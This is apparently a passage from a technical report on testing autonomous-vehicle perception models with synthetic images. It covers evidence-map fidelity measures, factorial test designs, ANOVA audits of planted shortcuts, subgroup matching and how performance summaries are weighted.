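Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on 90 photographs from KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car driving around Karlsruhe. They made three synthetic versions of each photograph, compared each version with the original, and counted the objects that a detector found in only one of the two. They ignored objects that looked small, using size as a rough stand-in for safety relevance. They then tried 125 settings of contrast, brightness and sharpness. For one detector and one set of synthetic images, there were 244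 safety-relevant disagreements with the worst setting and 215 with the best. The best setting differed between detectors, so adjusting a generator for one model may not help with another. They chose the settings and counted the disagreements on the same images, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

### Mapping the evidence

*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of the four kinds of fidelity shows why a model produced its output. Feature fidelity comes closest, but it compares all the values in a layer, including those with no influence on the output. The paper proposes Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), which compares only the parts of each image that the output depends on.

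A follow-up by Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, computes DFF in six steps:

1. Run the model on the photograph x and summarise its output as one number, s(x). For a steering model, this is the steering value. For a segmentation model, it is the average probability that a pixel belongs to the class of interest.
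2. Set a target t that differs from s(x) by 0.1.
3. Search for an altered image x′ that moves the output towards the target with as little change as possible.
4. Record how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colour channels. This gives a map M of the evidence.
5. Average the map within each cell of a 16 × 16 grid.
6. Do the same for the synthetic partner and compute the mean squared error between the two maps:

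DFF = (1/256) × Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²

The sum runs over the 256 cells. Despite its name, DFF is a distance, so a lower value means more similar evidence.

In the third step, the search adjusts the pixels in 60 or 80 small steps to minimise

(s(x′) − t)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

The first term is small when the output is near the target, and the second is small when the image has barely changed. TV, the total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and penalising it discourages speckle. The weights w and λ set the balance between the terms. The software keeps the image with the smallest change among the steps that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift. If no step gets that far, it keeps the image that produced the largest shift.

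On a grid of four cells, if the photograph's map is (0.04, 0, 0, 0) and the rendering's is (0, 0.04, 0, 0), the evidence has moved and DFF is (0.0016 + 0.0016)/4 = 0.0008. If the rendering's map is instead (0.08, 0, 0, 0), the evidence is in the same place, but DFF is still 0.0016/4 = 0.0004. A high value can therefore mean that the model relies on a different part of the image or that its output is harder to change.

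### Naming the parts of the scene

An engineer cannot tell what to fix from a difference between two maps alone, so *C-DFF*, a companion paper by Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), compares the evidence by scene part. A separate segmentation network assigns each cell of the grid to one of 19 classes, such as road, sky or person. The software averages the map over the cells of each class and compares the photograph's 19 averages with the synthetic image's, again by mean squared error. Subtracting each class's real average from its synthetic one shows whether that class gained or lost weight. If the road's average falls from 0.03 in the photograph to 0.01 in the synthetic image, and the sky's rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the renderer's sky is the obvious thing to inspect.

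The researchers applied this to 2,126 pairs of KITTI photographs and frames from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some KITTI recordings with the same camera path. On average, a steering model gave more weight to terrain, walls and sky in the rendered frames than in the photographs, and less to traffic signs, trucks and buildings.

The averages for small objects are unreliable because a distant cyclist may fill one cell or none. Errors by the segmentation network can also shift evidence from one class to another. In a check on 50 rendered images, the search for the steering model typically ended 0.40 away from its target, while the researchers' limit for a good result was 0.08. Many of the steering maps therefore don't show a change that would have produced the intended output. The follow-up study sets the target relative to the model's own output, as in the second step above, which should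 make the target easier to reach.

### Ten generators and three driving models

*Mechanism Parity* tests whether simpler measures could replace DFF. The researchers trained ten versions of a diffusion model to turn label maps from Virtual KITTI 2 into images like the dataset's rendered frames. One version learned only to reproduce the frames. Of the other nine, three were also rewarded for equal outputs, three for a low DFF, and three for both a low DFF and a small distance between the class averages.

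Each generator produced partners for 96 KITTI photographs from three scenes. Three models with fixed weights then processed the photographs and their partners. One predicts a steering value, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines. This gave 10 × 96 × 3 = 2,880 comparisons.

The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between output agreement and DFF. This coefficient works like Pearson's but uses the order of the values instead of their size. If close outputs reliably meant similar evidence, the coefficient would be near −1. The last column comes from 60 pairs in two scenes that the generators were not trained on.

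| Model | Average output agreement (maximum 1) | Correlation with DFF (95% interval) | Correlation in the new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | +0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.02 |

The correlations are weak, and the one for steering runs opposite to the expected direction, with closer outputs going with slightly larger differences in evidence. In the new scenes, none of the three correlations was distinguishable from zero. The distance between the models' internal features predicted DFF no better, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.20.

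Safaei and colleagues also found 426 cases, or 14.8% of the total, in which a generated image ranked well on appearance and output agreement but badly on evidence. If the two rankings were independent, the expected share would be 13.5%. Images that ranked well on appearance and output agreement were therefore no less likely than others to rank badly on evidence.

However, the outputs in this benchmark did not agree well. For the drivable area, agreement, measured as the IoU of the two marked regions, averaged only 0.45. The van's makers would reject such images without looking at any evidence map. "Ranked well" is also relative, since one of the published examples for lane lines had an output agreement of only 0.20. The study shows that output agreement and evidence agreement are nearly unrelated across mostly poor matches. It tells us less about pairs with almost equal outputs, which are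 the ones that could mislead a tester.

The results on appearance need a similar qualification. A standard measure of visual similarity had a correlation of at most 0.22 with DFF, in either direction. But that measure compared each generated image with the rendered frame that the generator was meant to reproduce, whereas DFF compared it with the photograph. An image can look just like the rendered frame and still differ from the photograph in ways that affect the model, so the result does not show that resemblance to the photograph is uninformative.

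### Can the maps reveal a wrong reason?

A measure that was pure noise would also correlate weakly with everything. The researchers therefore built a model they knew used the wrong evidence. They added a small patch to the top left of the training images and retrained two copies of the steering model. For one copy, the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering value and the road gave no information about it. For the other, the patch was uninformative, so the copy had to use the road.

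They then took 60 new frames and set the patch to match the original model's own output. On these frames, both copies agreed with the original equally well, with a score of 0.66, but their evidence maps differed. The copy that used the patch had 3.5 times as much of its map inside the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. DFF from the original was 0.00049 for the copy that used the patch, about twice the 0.00023 for the copy that used the road.

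This shows that the maps can expose a crude shortcut in the steering model. It is weaker support for the way testers would use DFF, because it compares two models on the same image instead of one model on two images. When the researchers planted a false cue in synthetic images, using a simplified search, they found no significant response. They attribute this to the simplified search and leave a proper test for future work. They also could not build a similar control for the other two models.

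The control also provides a rough scale for the benchmark. For the steering model, images from the plainest generator had an average DFF of 0.00024, about the distance between the original model and the copy that still used the road. This is only suggestive, because the frames and the type of comparison differ, but a value of that size need not mean that the model has switched to a false cue.

### How noisy the maps are

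To measure the noise, the researchers restarted the search from slightly different images. The rank correlation between the resulting maps was 0.82 for steering and above 0.9 for the other two models, so chance in the search seems to be a minor problem. When they replaced the steering model's weights with random ones, the new map still had a correlation of 0.56 with the original, so part of the pattern comes from the image and not from anything the model has learned.

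The choice of method matters more. The researchers recomputed the maps from gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. For the drivable-area model, the two methods ranked the pairs similarly by how much the evidence differed, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines, so testers using different methods on those two models would pick out mostly different pairs.

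The results for the drivable-area model are the most trustworthy because both methods agree on them. With either method, the model's output agreement had little relation to DFF, which is the study's best support for the claim that outputs can't be used to tell what evidence a model relies on. The model is also the main exception in the results on appearance, since images in the new scenes that looked more like their rendered frames had clearly lower DFF (a correlation of −0.41).

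Safaei and colleagues accept that DFF is too imprecise to rank individual generators. One of their generators produced badly distorted images but still had the lowest average distance between class averages for the lane-line model. They recommend using the measure to select suspicious pairs for a person to inspect. Each map takes only about a second to compute on a graphics processor.

DFF values are not comparable between models, because the searches use different settings and the outputs have different units. A steering model with a value of 0.0002 does not necessarily use more consistent evidence than a lane-line model with 0.0003. Each model therefore needs its own threshold. The studies set it at the 90th or 95th percentile of DFF on a first set of pairs, so about 90% or 95% of pairs like these will pass, however different their maps are. A more informative threshold, which *Quantifying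 Fidelity* mentions, would be based on how much the maps differ between matched pairs of real images.

### Training a generator to preserve the evidence

If DFF measures something useful, engineers might use it to improve the generator. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, a small network chose settings for each scene, such as the random seed, the contrast and how closely the generator followed its input. After the network was trained partly to reduce DFF, DFF on new pairs fell for all three models and the outputs agreed better. For lane lines, however, training the network on outputs alone reduced DFF slightly more.

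*Mechanism Parity* did not reproduce this success. None of the nine generators with additional goals had a significantly lower DFF than the plain one, and the three tuned for the steering model produced distorted images throughout. The sample of 96 pairs may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The later study retrained the generator's weights instead of choosing a few settings, and it evaluated the results differently. Safaei and colleagues cannot say which change explains the different outcome.

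### What a mismatch proves

The model can be right about both images even when the DFF is large. The van's detector might recognise a pedestrian by her head in one image and by her legs in the other, and both are good evidence. The rendering might also shift by a few pixels, which moves the map even if the model behaves identically.

The makers can test a suspected difference by changing the evidence. If the map suggests that the detector depends on the sharp outline of rendered pedestrians, they can soften the outline in both versions. If the detector then stops detecting only the rendered pedestrian, the suspicion was right, and they should not expect synthetic results in fog to hold in reality. If it still detects the pedestrian in both, the outline was not essential.

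A small DFF proves even less about safety, since it shows only that one model used similar evidence in one pair of still images. Safaei and colleagues therefore propose treating a mismatch as a possible reason to hold back or investigate a synthetic result, but a match as removing only one of many concerns.

DFF also needs a matching real image for each synthetic one, and these are seldom available for rare conditions. *Quantifying Fidelity* recommends the measure mainly for synthetic copies of real scenes. When testers deliberately change a scene, the paper suggests comparing the maps across the synthetic variations instead. For example, the makers could add fog to a rendering and check whether the detector still relies on the pedestrian's body. This would show whether the evidence changes within the simulation, but not whether real fog has the same effect.

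### Comparing which conditions matter

A method from the engineering company Bosch does without pixel-level maps and exact partners. In the patent application *Computer-implemented method for testing conformance between real and synthetic images*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and Woehrle (2022) compare which conditions affect the model most on real and on synthetic images. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the conditions to vary, such as rain, cloud cover and the height of the sun, with a set of values for each.
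2. Render images for chosen combinations, and collect photographs that come as close as possible to the same combinations.
3. Run the model on both sets and score every image.
4. For each condition, compute the average score at each value and subtract the lowest average from the highest. The result is the model's sensitivity to that condition. (An analysis of variance can serve the same purpose.)
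5. Rank the conditions by sensitivity, once for the photographs and once for the synthetic images, and compare the two rankings.

If the model is sensitive to a condition in photographs but not in renderings, the generator probably does not reproduce that condition properly. The van's makers might find:

| Condition | Sensitivity on photographs | Sensitivity on renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.40 | 0.35 |
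| Clothing | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Time of day | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Weather | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Clothing ranks second on photographs and last on renderings, perhaps because the renderer draws clothing too uniformly. Kendall's tau is one of the measures suggested in the application for comparing rankings. It is the number of pairs of conditions that come in the same order in both lists, minus the number that don't, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

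The makers could then repair the renderer. The application also allows them to drop conditions until the two rankings agree, and here dropping clothing would be enough. They would then have to test clothing on photographs. But dropping conditions makes it easy for the rankings to agree by chance. Four conditions can be ranked in 24 ways, and 10 of these would match any given ranking after dropping at most one condition. The makers should therefore confirm the agreement on new images.

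The rankings can match even when a condition has opposite effects on photographs and renderings. If recall is 0.9 by day and 0.7 at night on photographs, but 0.7 by day and 0.9 at night on renderings, the sensitivity is 0.2 for both. A second version of the method subtracts the synthetic score from the real one for matching conditions, then measures how this difference varies. It would detect the reversal (+0.2 by day and −0.2 at night), but only if the engineers keep the sign.

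The application illustrates the method with example code but gives no experimental results, and there does not seem to be a published paper that tests it. An earlier study, *Model Validation for Vision Systems via Graphics Simulation* (Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues, 2015), explored a related idea in video surveillance. It examined how far the assumptions built into vision algorithms break down as conditions change, in both simulated and real data.

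The makers would also need enough photographs for every value of every condition, because chance alone produces some sensitivity. If clothing had no effect and the true recall were 0.9 for each of the five types, the highest and lowest measured recall would still differ by about 0.07 on average with 100 real pedestrians per type. With 25 per type, they would differ by about 0.14, which is more than the sensitivity to weather in the table.

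## Whether performance stays stable as conditions change

The fourth premise in the argument for robustness is that the test uses the right design and statistic to measure stability. The design determines which combinations of conditions the van's makers test, and the statistic summarizes the results. Before choosing a design, the makers have to decide what should stay the same when conditions change.

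### Three definitions

"The detector copes with changing conditions" can mean any of the following:

1. Invariance: the output stays the same under every allowed change. *The detector draws the same box around a pedestrian whatever the colour of her coat.*
2. Requirement satisfaction: a stated requirement stays satisfied under every change that is irrelevant to it. *The detector finds every pedestrian within 20 metres, whatever they wear and whatever the weather.*
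3. Stability: expected performance stays within a tolerance across the input domain. *Recall differs by at most 0.05 between any two of the 720 combinations.*

A detector can meet one definition and fail another:

| Detector | Invariance | Requirement (finds everyone within 20 m) | Stability (tolerance 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never draws a box | yes | no | yes |
| Misses a different 5% of pedestrians in every combination | no | no | yes |
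| Finds everyone within 20 m, but recall beyond 40 m is 0.9 by day and 0.5 at night | no | yes | no |

A detector that never draws a box misses every pedestrian, but it counts as invariant and stable because its output never changes and its recall is 0 under every condition. Tests of invariance and stability therefore also need to require a minimum level of performance, such as a recall of at least 0.9 in every combination of conditions. In *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), the robustness score for a combination of changes is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under that combination, so a constant wrong answer scores zero.

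The makers also have to say whether the tolerance limits the difference from a baseline condition or the difference between any two conditions. If recall is 0.90 in fog, 0.95 in clear weather and 1.00 in rain, every value is within 0.05 of the clear-weather result, but fog and rain differ by 0.10.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard numbered 24029-2, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. That is closer to invariance than to a tolerance on recall, and the definition doesn't mention whether the output is correct. Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies. The standard associates stability with input changes that are only noise, and sensitivity with changes that carry information. (A note in the published text describes a more sensitive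 network as less likely to change its output when the change is informative. This contradicts the definition and looks like an editing error, since the 2022 draft had it the other way round.)

A detector needs both properties, since its boxes should stay the same when a pedestrian's coat changes colour but move when the pedestrian moves. Which property is desirable depends on the task. In *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, Liao (2024) gives the example of a model that assesses the size of vegetables, which would be useless if size made no difference to its output.

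According to ISO/IEC 24029-2, engineers can check whether the variation stays under a threshold across a given domain, or they can find the largest domain in which the network is stable. Liao gives the example of a model that works well on images rotated by less than 10 degrees and badly beyond that. The model fails a threshold test over all rotations, but the second approach shows that it is stable up to 10 degrees, which may be enough for a camera bolted to a van.

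The standard is about formal methods, which aim to prove such properties mathematically. Tests on a sample of images can provide only statistical evidence.

### Changing one condition at a time

The simplest design starts from a baseline and changes one condition at a time. Suppose the detector's true recall is:

| | Light clothing | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Night | 0.95 | 0.65 |

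The makers use light clothing by day as the baseline. Recall drops 1 point when they change only the clothing to dark, and 2 points when they change only the time of day to night. Both drops are within the tolerance of 0.05, or 5 points. The makers never test dark clothing at night, where recall is 32 points below the baseline.

If the two effects added up, recall for dark clothing at night would be 0.97 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.94. The true value is 29 points lower. This difference is the interaction between clothing and time of day, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. Adding more images in the three tested conditions would not reveal it.

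Changing one condition at a time covers 15 of the 720 combinations in the van's full description. This is a reasonable way to look for large effects around one baseline, but it can't support a claim about stability across the domain.

### Changing several conditions together

A full factorial design tests every combination, so it can measure every interaction. A fractional factorial design tests a selected part of them. With random sampling, the makers draw a value for each condition independently for every image. For five conditions with two values each, the designs compare as follows:

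| Design | Combinations | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 6 | the effect of each condition from one baseline |
| Fractional factorial, 8 runs | 8 | the average effect of each condition, mixed with interactions between pairs |
| Fractional factorial, 16 runs | 16 | average effects and interactions between pairs, if larger groups of conditions don't interact |
| Full factorial | 32 | all effects and interactions |
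| Random sampling | varies | average effects and interactions, if the sample is large enough |

A full factorial also estimates each effect more precisely from the same number of images. With 960 images, changing one factor at a time leaves 160 for each of the six combinations, so each effect is a comparison between 160 images and 160 others. A full factorial has only 30 images per combination, but half of all the images are by day and half at night, so the effect of night is a comparison between 480 images and 480 others. The same is true of the other four conditions, and the margin of error for each effect is about 40% smaller.

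Average effects can still mislead. In the recall example, night lowers recall by 2 points in light clothing and 31 in dark clothing. The average over the two types of clothing is 16.5 points, which is far from the effect for either type. The makers should therefore look at the interactions before they quote an average effect.

Random sampling needs no special plan and works with continuous conditions such as the sun's angle. If the makers draw uniformly from their 720 combinations, about 100 of 1,500 images would show dark clothing at night. If they draw combinations as often as they occur in real traffic, they might get very few such images. The pairwise tests described earlier may not separate the effects of different conditions.

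### Are eight runs enough for five conditions?

Sarkar's 2026 paper *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* proposes fractional factorial designs for testing vision models. Its claim that eight runs are enough to keep the main effects (the average effects of single factors) of five two-level factors unconfounded is wrong under standard theory.

The paper's design has factors A to E, each coded as −1 or +1. It includes all eight combinations of A, B and C and sets the other two by the rules D = A × B and E = A × C. If the van's makers used it with the true recall values from the example, and if weather, distance and occlusion had no effect, they would get these results:

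| Run | A: time | B: clothing | C: weather | D: distance | E: occlusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | light | clear | far | partial | 0.97 |
| 2 | night | light | clear | near | none | 0.95 |
| 3 | day | dark | clear | near | partial | 0.96 |
| 4 | night | dark | clear | far | none | 0.65 |
| 5 | day | light | fog | far | none | 0.97 |
| 6 | night | light | fog | near | partial | 0.95 |
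| 7 | day | dark | fog | near | none | 0.96 |
| 8 | night | dark | fog | far | partial | 0.65 |

Average recall is 0.955 for near pedestrians and 0.81 for far ones. Distance has no effect on recall in this example, but the makers would conclude from these averages that it lowers recall by 14.5 points. Every image of dark clothing at night shows a far pedestrian, so the design cannot separate the effect of distance from the interaction between clothing and time of day. Rendering a thousand images per run would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

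A design's resolution describes this limitation. According to NIST's *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*, a resolution III design mixes main effects with two-factor interactions. Resolution IV separates main effects from those interactions but mixes the interactions with one another. Resolution V separates all of these effects and mixes two-factor interactions only with interactions among three or more factors. Sarkar labels the eight-run design resolution IV, but NIST lists five factors in eight runs as resolution III and gives a resolution V design with 16 runs. A textbook appendix, *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*, lists the same eight-run design with "None" in the column for clear effects.

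NIST recommends such small designs for screening, when engineers want to pick out a few important factors from many and can assume that interactions matter much less. After the eight runs above, the makers could render a nearby pedestrian in dark clothing at night. If recall stayed at 0.65, they would know that distance was not the cause. Starting with sixteen runs would avoid the problem.

Testing only two levels of each condition also can't reveal a drop in performance between them. In Sarkar's design, the low level for an object's orientation covers the first ten of 40 possible values and the high level covers the last ten, so a model that fails only on the 20 values in between would pass.

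### Predicting combinations from smaller tests

If each interaction involves only a few conditions, testers can predict the results of larger combinations from smaller ones. Arif and colleagues start by assuming that changes act independently. If accuracy is 0.9 under one change and 0.8 under another, it should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under both. A measured value far from 0.72 indicates an interaction. For the van, the same calculation, adjusted for the baseline of 0.97, gives 0.94 for dark clothing at night, far above the measured 0.65.

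When changes do interact, the researchers train a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on the results of tests with at most two changes. Three changes at six levels each, including "no change", give 216 combinations. The researchers ran the 91 with at most two changes and predicted the 125 with all three. They tried this on four image tasks and one language task. In the hardest region, where all three changes were at level 3 or above, the predicted average accuracy was off by at most 0.109. Training on these 91 combinations also gave lower errors than training on 91 picked at random.

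An error of 0.109 is small enough for deciding where to test next but too large for deciding whether a model passes, since a predicted score of 0.90 could actually be 0.79. Most of the image changes were also simple, such as blur, brightness and zoom. Clothing, weather and background may interact less predictably, as with the minivan described earlier, which a classifier mistook for a snowplough.

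### Analysis of variance on the model's loss

Once the makers have their results, they need to tell real effects from chance. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares how much the average loss differs between the levels of a condition with how much the loss varies among images at the same level. For a condition with g levels and N images in total,

F = [Σ n_l (m_l − m)² / (g − 1)] ÷ [Σ (loss_i − m_l)² / (N − g)]

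Here n_l is the number of images at level l, m_l is their average loss, and m is the average loss over all images. The first sum runs over the levels, and the second runs over the images, comparing each image's loss with the average for its level. If the condition makes no difference, F is usually close to 1.

Suppose the makers test 100 pedestrians in each cell of the recall example and count a miss as a loss of 1 and a detection as 0. They get 3 and 4 misses in the two daytime cells, and 5 and 35 in the two night cells. The average loss is 0.035 by day and 0.20 at night, which gives F ≈ 28 for time of day. For clothing, F ≈ 24. By chance alone, F would exceed 3.9 about 5% of the time.

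These two values show that both conditions affect performance, but they don't show that the drop occurs almost entirely when the two conditions are combined. Showing that requires a two-way ANOVA, which gives the interaction its own F value, here also about 24.

F depends on the number of images, so it does not measure harm. With ten times as many images and the same miss rates, F for time of day would rise to about 280, although night would be no more dangerous. Testers should report the difference in recall along with F.

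### Planted faults in simple shapes

Sarkar applies ANOVA to the loss of models with known faults. The first experiment uses dSprites, a dataset of squares, ellipses and hearts in 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. A small network had to identify the shape. Its 30,000 training images had two planted faults:

- Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could use position as a shortcut.
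- The images included only 5 of the 40 orientations, which left a gap in coverage.

The network got every training image right but only 49.9% of images in which all the factors varied evenly. An audit on 5,000 such images gave these values of F:

| Factor | F before correction | F after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 219.7 | 8.3 |
| Orientation | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Size | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.0 |
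| Vertical position | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Testing five factors at once raises the chance of a false alarm, so Sarkar uses a stricter significance threshold for most of them. All five were significant before this correction. A second check showed that accuracy dropped most on the unseen orientations, so the paper classifies orientation as a coverage gap. It classifies horizontal position as a shortcut.

The evidence that horizontal position is a shortcut is weak. Size had a larger F value and was just as irrelevant to the task. Under the paper's rule, a significant irrelevant factor without a coverage gap is a shortcut, but the table doesn't label size or vertical position as one. Someone who didn't know about the planted faults would probably have suspected size first.

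A one-way ANOVA is also badly suited to finding this kind of shortcut. If a network predicted shape from position alone, its prediction would be right for a third of the shapes at every position in a balanced set. The average loss would therefore be about the same at every position, and F would be close to 1. The shortcut would instead appear as an interaction between shape and position, with a low loss for squares on the left and a high loss for squares on the right. For the same reason, the drop in F from 2.1 to 1.0 is weak evidence that the shortcut is gone. Sarkar acknowledges that one-way ANOVA measures only average effects and that settings with strong interactions may need larger designs.

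For the correction, the study added 2,000 images with varied orientations and 500 pairs of images that differed only in horizontal position. It also tried a penalty that pushed the network to represent both images in each pair the same way.

### Rendered scenes and the results of retraining

The second experiment used a segmentation network and software that draws scenes with three objects. Only the objects' material varied across the 500 training scenes, while light direction, light intensity, background, camera angle and occlusion stayed the same. The audit on 400 balanced scenes gave F = 89.8 for the background, far above light intensity (10.3), occlusion (5.9) and light direction (5.8). This result makes sense because the network was trained only on plain backgrounds.

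The table shows how both networks performed on separate test images after retraining:

| Additional training data | Accuracy on dSprites | mIoU on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0.948 |
| Targeted data with the penalty | 75.1% | 0.998 |
| Targeted data without the penalty | 79.0% | 0.9995 |
| Random synthetic data | 82.4% | 1.000 |
| Domain randomization (broad random variation) | 85.1% | 1.000 |

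Targeted data helped a lot, but uniform sampling did as well or better in both experiments. Sarkar treats the uniform results on dSprites as an ideal reference because they use the full balanced dataset. But anyone who controls the generator can sample it uniformly, so the van's makers would have that option. The audit adds a partial explanation of why the original model fails, which an overall score can't provide.

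The penalty made results slightly worse, and suppressing one sensitivity seemed to raise others. In the scenes, F for the background fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and F for light intensity from 10.3 to 97.6. On dSprites, F for size rose from 5.8 to 26.3. Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that the network uses the freed capacity for other irrelevant cues.

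F is a ratio, so part of its rise may simply come from less variation within each level. The mIoU after the correction was 0.998, only 0.002 short of a perfect score. If the score is roughly an average over three equally common camera angles, even the worst angle can fall short by only about 0.006. Camera angle may therefore account for much more of the remaining error while lowering the score very little. The study doesn't report the same audit for the network retrained without the penalty, which would help to show whether the penalty was responsible. Testers who fix one weakness should in any case rerun the whole test, because retraining produces a new model.

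### Finding a generator that changes two things at once

The paper's third experiment tests whether the generator's paired images differ only in the intended factor. Sarkar compared two programs that draw coloured shapes. In one, the style setting changed only the style. In the other, the "rough" style also made the shape 30% larger and the "sketchy" style made it 21% smaller, so a large sketchy shape was about as big as a medium clean one.

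With the faulty generator, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Both changes are consistent with the fault, because some of the variation in size now came from the style setting. But F for shape fell by 4.1, although neither program linked shape to style. The rise of 4.7 for style is not much larger, and the study reports only one comparison.

The method would also be hard to use on a real generator. The makers of the van have no perfect version of their editing model to compare it with, and a high F for style might only mean that the detector is sensitive to style. The method would miss the leak if size didn't affect the model's loss. Where they can, testers should measure the other factor directly, for example by counting the pixels of each pedestrian before and after an edit.

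### Weak subgroups and correlated factors

A subgroup can look weak because of something that tends to accompany it. Suppose the van's recall for pedestrians is 0.90 in dry weather and 0.75 in rain, whether or not they carry umbrellas. If 80% of the pedestrians with umbrellas are in the rain, recall for that group is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.78. If 20% of the others are in the rain, recall for them is 0.87. Umbrellas appear to lower recall by 9 points, although they have no effect. This problem arises in photographs and in simulations where people walk around freely. A factorial design avoids it by making umbrellas equally common in all weathers.

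Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, developed a test for this. They trained a segmentation network on 7,394 images from the CARLA simulator and recorded its IoU on 24,424 pedestrians in them. The simulator uses a set of 3D pedestrian models, and the network did worst on numbers 9 and 23. To find out whether the 3D models themselves were the cause, the researchers compared each of them with the four on which the network did best:

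1. Take each pedestrian in the smaller of the two groups.
2. Find the most similar pedestrian in the other group by distance, visible share, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position.
3. Discard the pair if the two are too different.
4. Average the difference in IoU over the remaining pairs.

The table shows how far the weak models lagged behind:

| Compared with | Model 9, all pedestrians | Model 9, matched | Model 23, all pedestrians | Model 23, matched |
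|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Model 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Model 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Model 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The gap for model 9 mostly vanished after matching, so its pedestrians had probably just appeared in harder situations, and more training images of it would be unlikely to help much. The gap for model 23 grew slightly, which suggests a real weakness. The training data also contained only half as many examples of model 23 as of model 26, the best performer.

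Matching also helps locate the hard situations. When Gannamaneni and colleagues split the pedestrians of model 4 into those with a match in model 9 and those without, the average IoU was 0.41 for matched pedestrians and 0.60 for the rest. They made this split without using the IoU, so the recorded features must contain information about what made some pedestrians hard.

The analysis left out pedestrians whom the network missed completely, who matter most for an emergency brake. It also measured performance on the training images. Matching can account only for recorded features, so an unrecorded one, such as contrast with the background, could still explain the gap for model 23.

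Matching can also hide a real weakness. Children cover fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, which may be why a detector misses them. Comparing 3D models of children only with adult models that cover equally few pixels would then make the gap disappear, even though the detector is worse at finding children. The van's makers should match on conditions that don't depend on who the pedestrian is, such as weather and distance, and not on ones that do, such as size in the image.

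With a renderer, they could settle the question by putting a different person in the same spot and rendering the scene again. Gannamaneni and colleagues chose matching because creating new scenes for many pedestrians takes too much computation. The makers could use matching to rule out some suspected causes, then re-render a few hundred scenes for those that remain.

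## The average, the worst subgroup and the worst single image

Suppose the van's makers have measured the detector's miss rate for each of the 720 combinations. Whether the detector passes can depend on how they summarize those rates.

### Three summaries of the same results

Let z be a subgroup, p(z) its share of all cases, and r(z) the model's expected error on it. For a detector, r(z) can be the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. The average error is

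average = Σ p(z) × r(z),

summed over subgroups that don't overlap and together cover the domain. The worst-subgroup error leaves out the shares:

worst subgroup = max r(z).

The worst single image is the one with the highest loss among all images x that the description allows, each with its correct label y:

worst image = max L(N(x), y),

where N is the model under test. If a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0, this maximum is 1 as soon as the detector misses one pedestrian anywhere in the domain.

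Suppose the detector's recall is 0.60 in the 2% of the van's encounters that involve dark clothing at night, and 0.99 in the other 98%. The average recall is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.982, while recall in the worst subgroup is 0.60. The worst single image is one in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

The worst-subgroup figure depends on how finely the makers divide the domain. For example, recall for pedestrians in dark clothing at night might be 0.85 up to 20 metres and 0.35 beyond, with equally many pedestrians in each range. Splitting this subgroup by distance would then lower the worst recall from 0.60 to 0.35 but leave the average at 0.982.

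Accuracy on ImageNet-D, whose makers kept only images that several models got wrong, is none of these three quantities.

### How sampling sets the average

The figure of 0.982 uses the shares found in traffic. In a synthetic test, the makers decide how many images to render for each combination, and their choice changes the average:

| Sampling | Share of dark clothing at night | Average recall |
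|---|---|---|
| As in traffic | 2% | 0.982 |
| Equal numbers for all 720 combinations | 6.7% | 0.964 |
| Half dark clothing at night, half everything else | 50% | 0.795 |

The detector is the same in all three rows. The weights can also reverse a comparison between two detectors. A second detector with a recall of 0.90 on dark clothing at night and 0.97 elsewhere would average 0.969 in traffic, below the first detector's 0.982. With equal numbers of each combination, it would average 0.965 and score slightly higher than the first.

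The makers can correct this without rendering new images if they have kept the results for each combination. They can multiply each result by that combination's share in traffic and add up the products. The accuracy of the answer depends on how well they estimate those shares.

Traffic shares still treat all misses as equally bad. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure times severity, which adds a factor s(z) for the harm done by an error:

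expected harm = Σ p(z) × r(z) × s(z).

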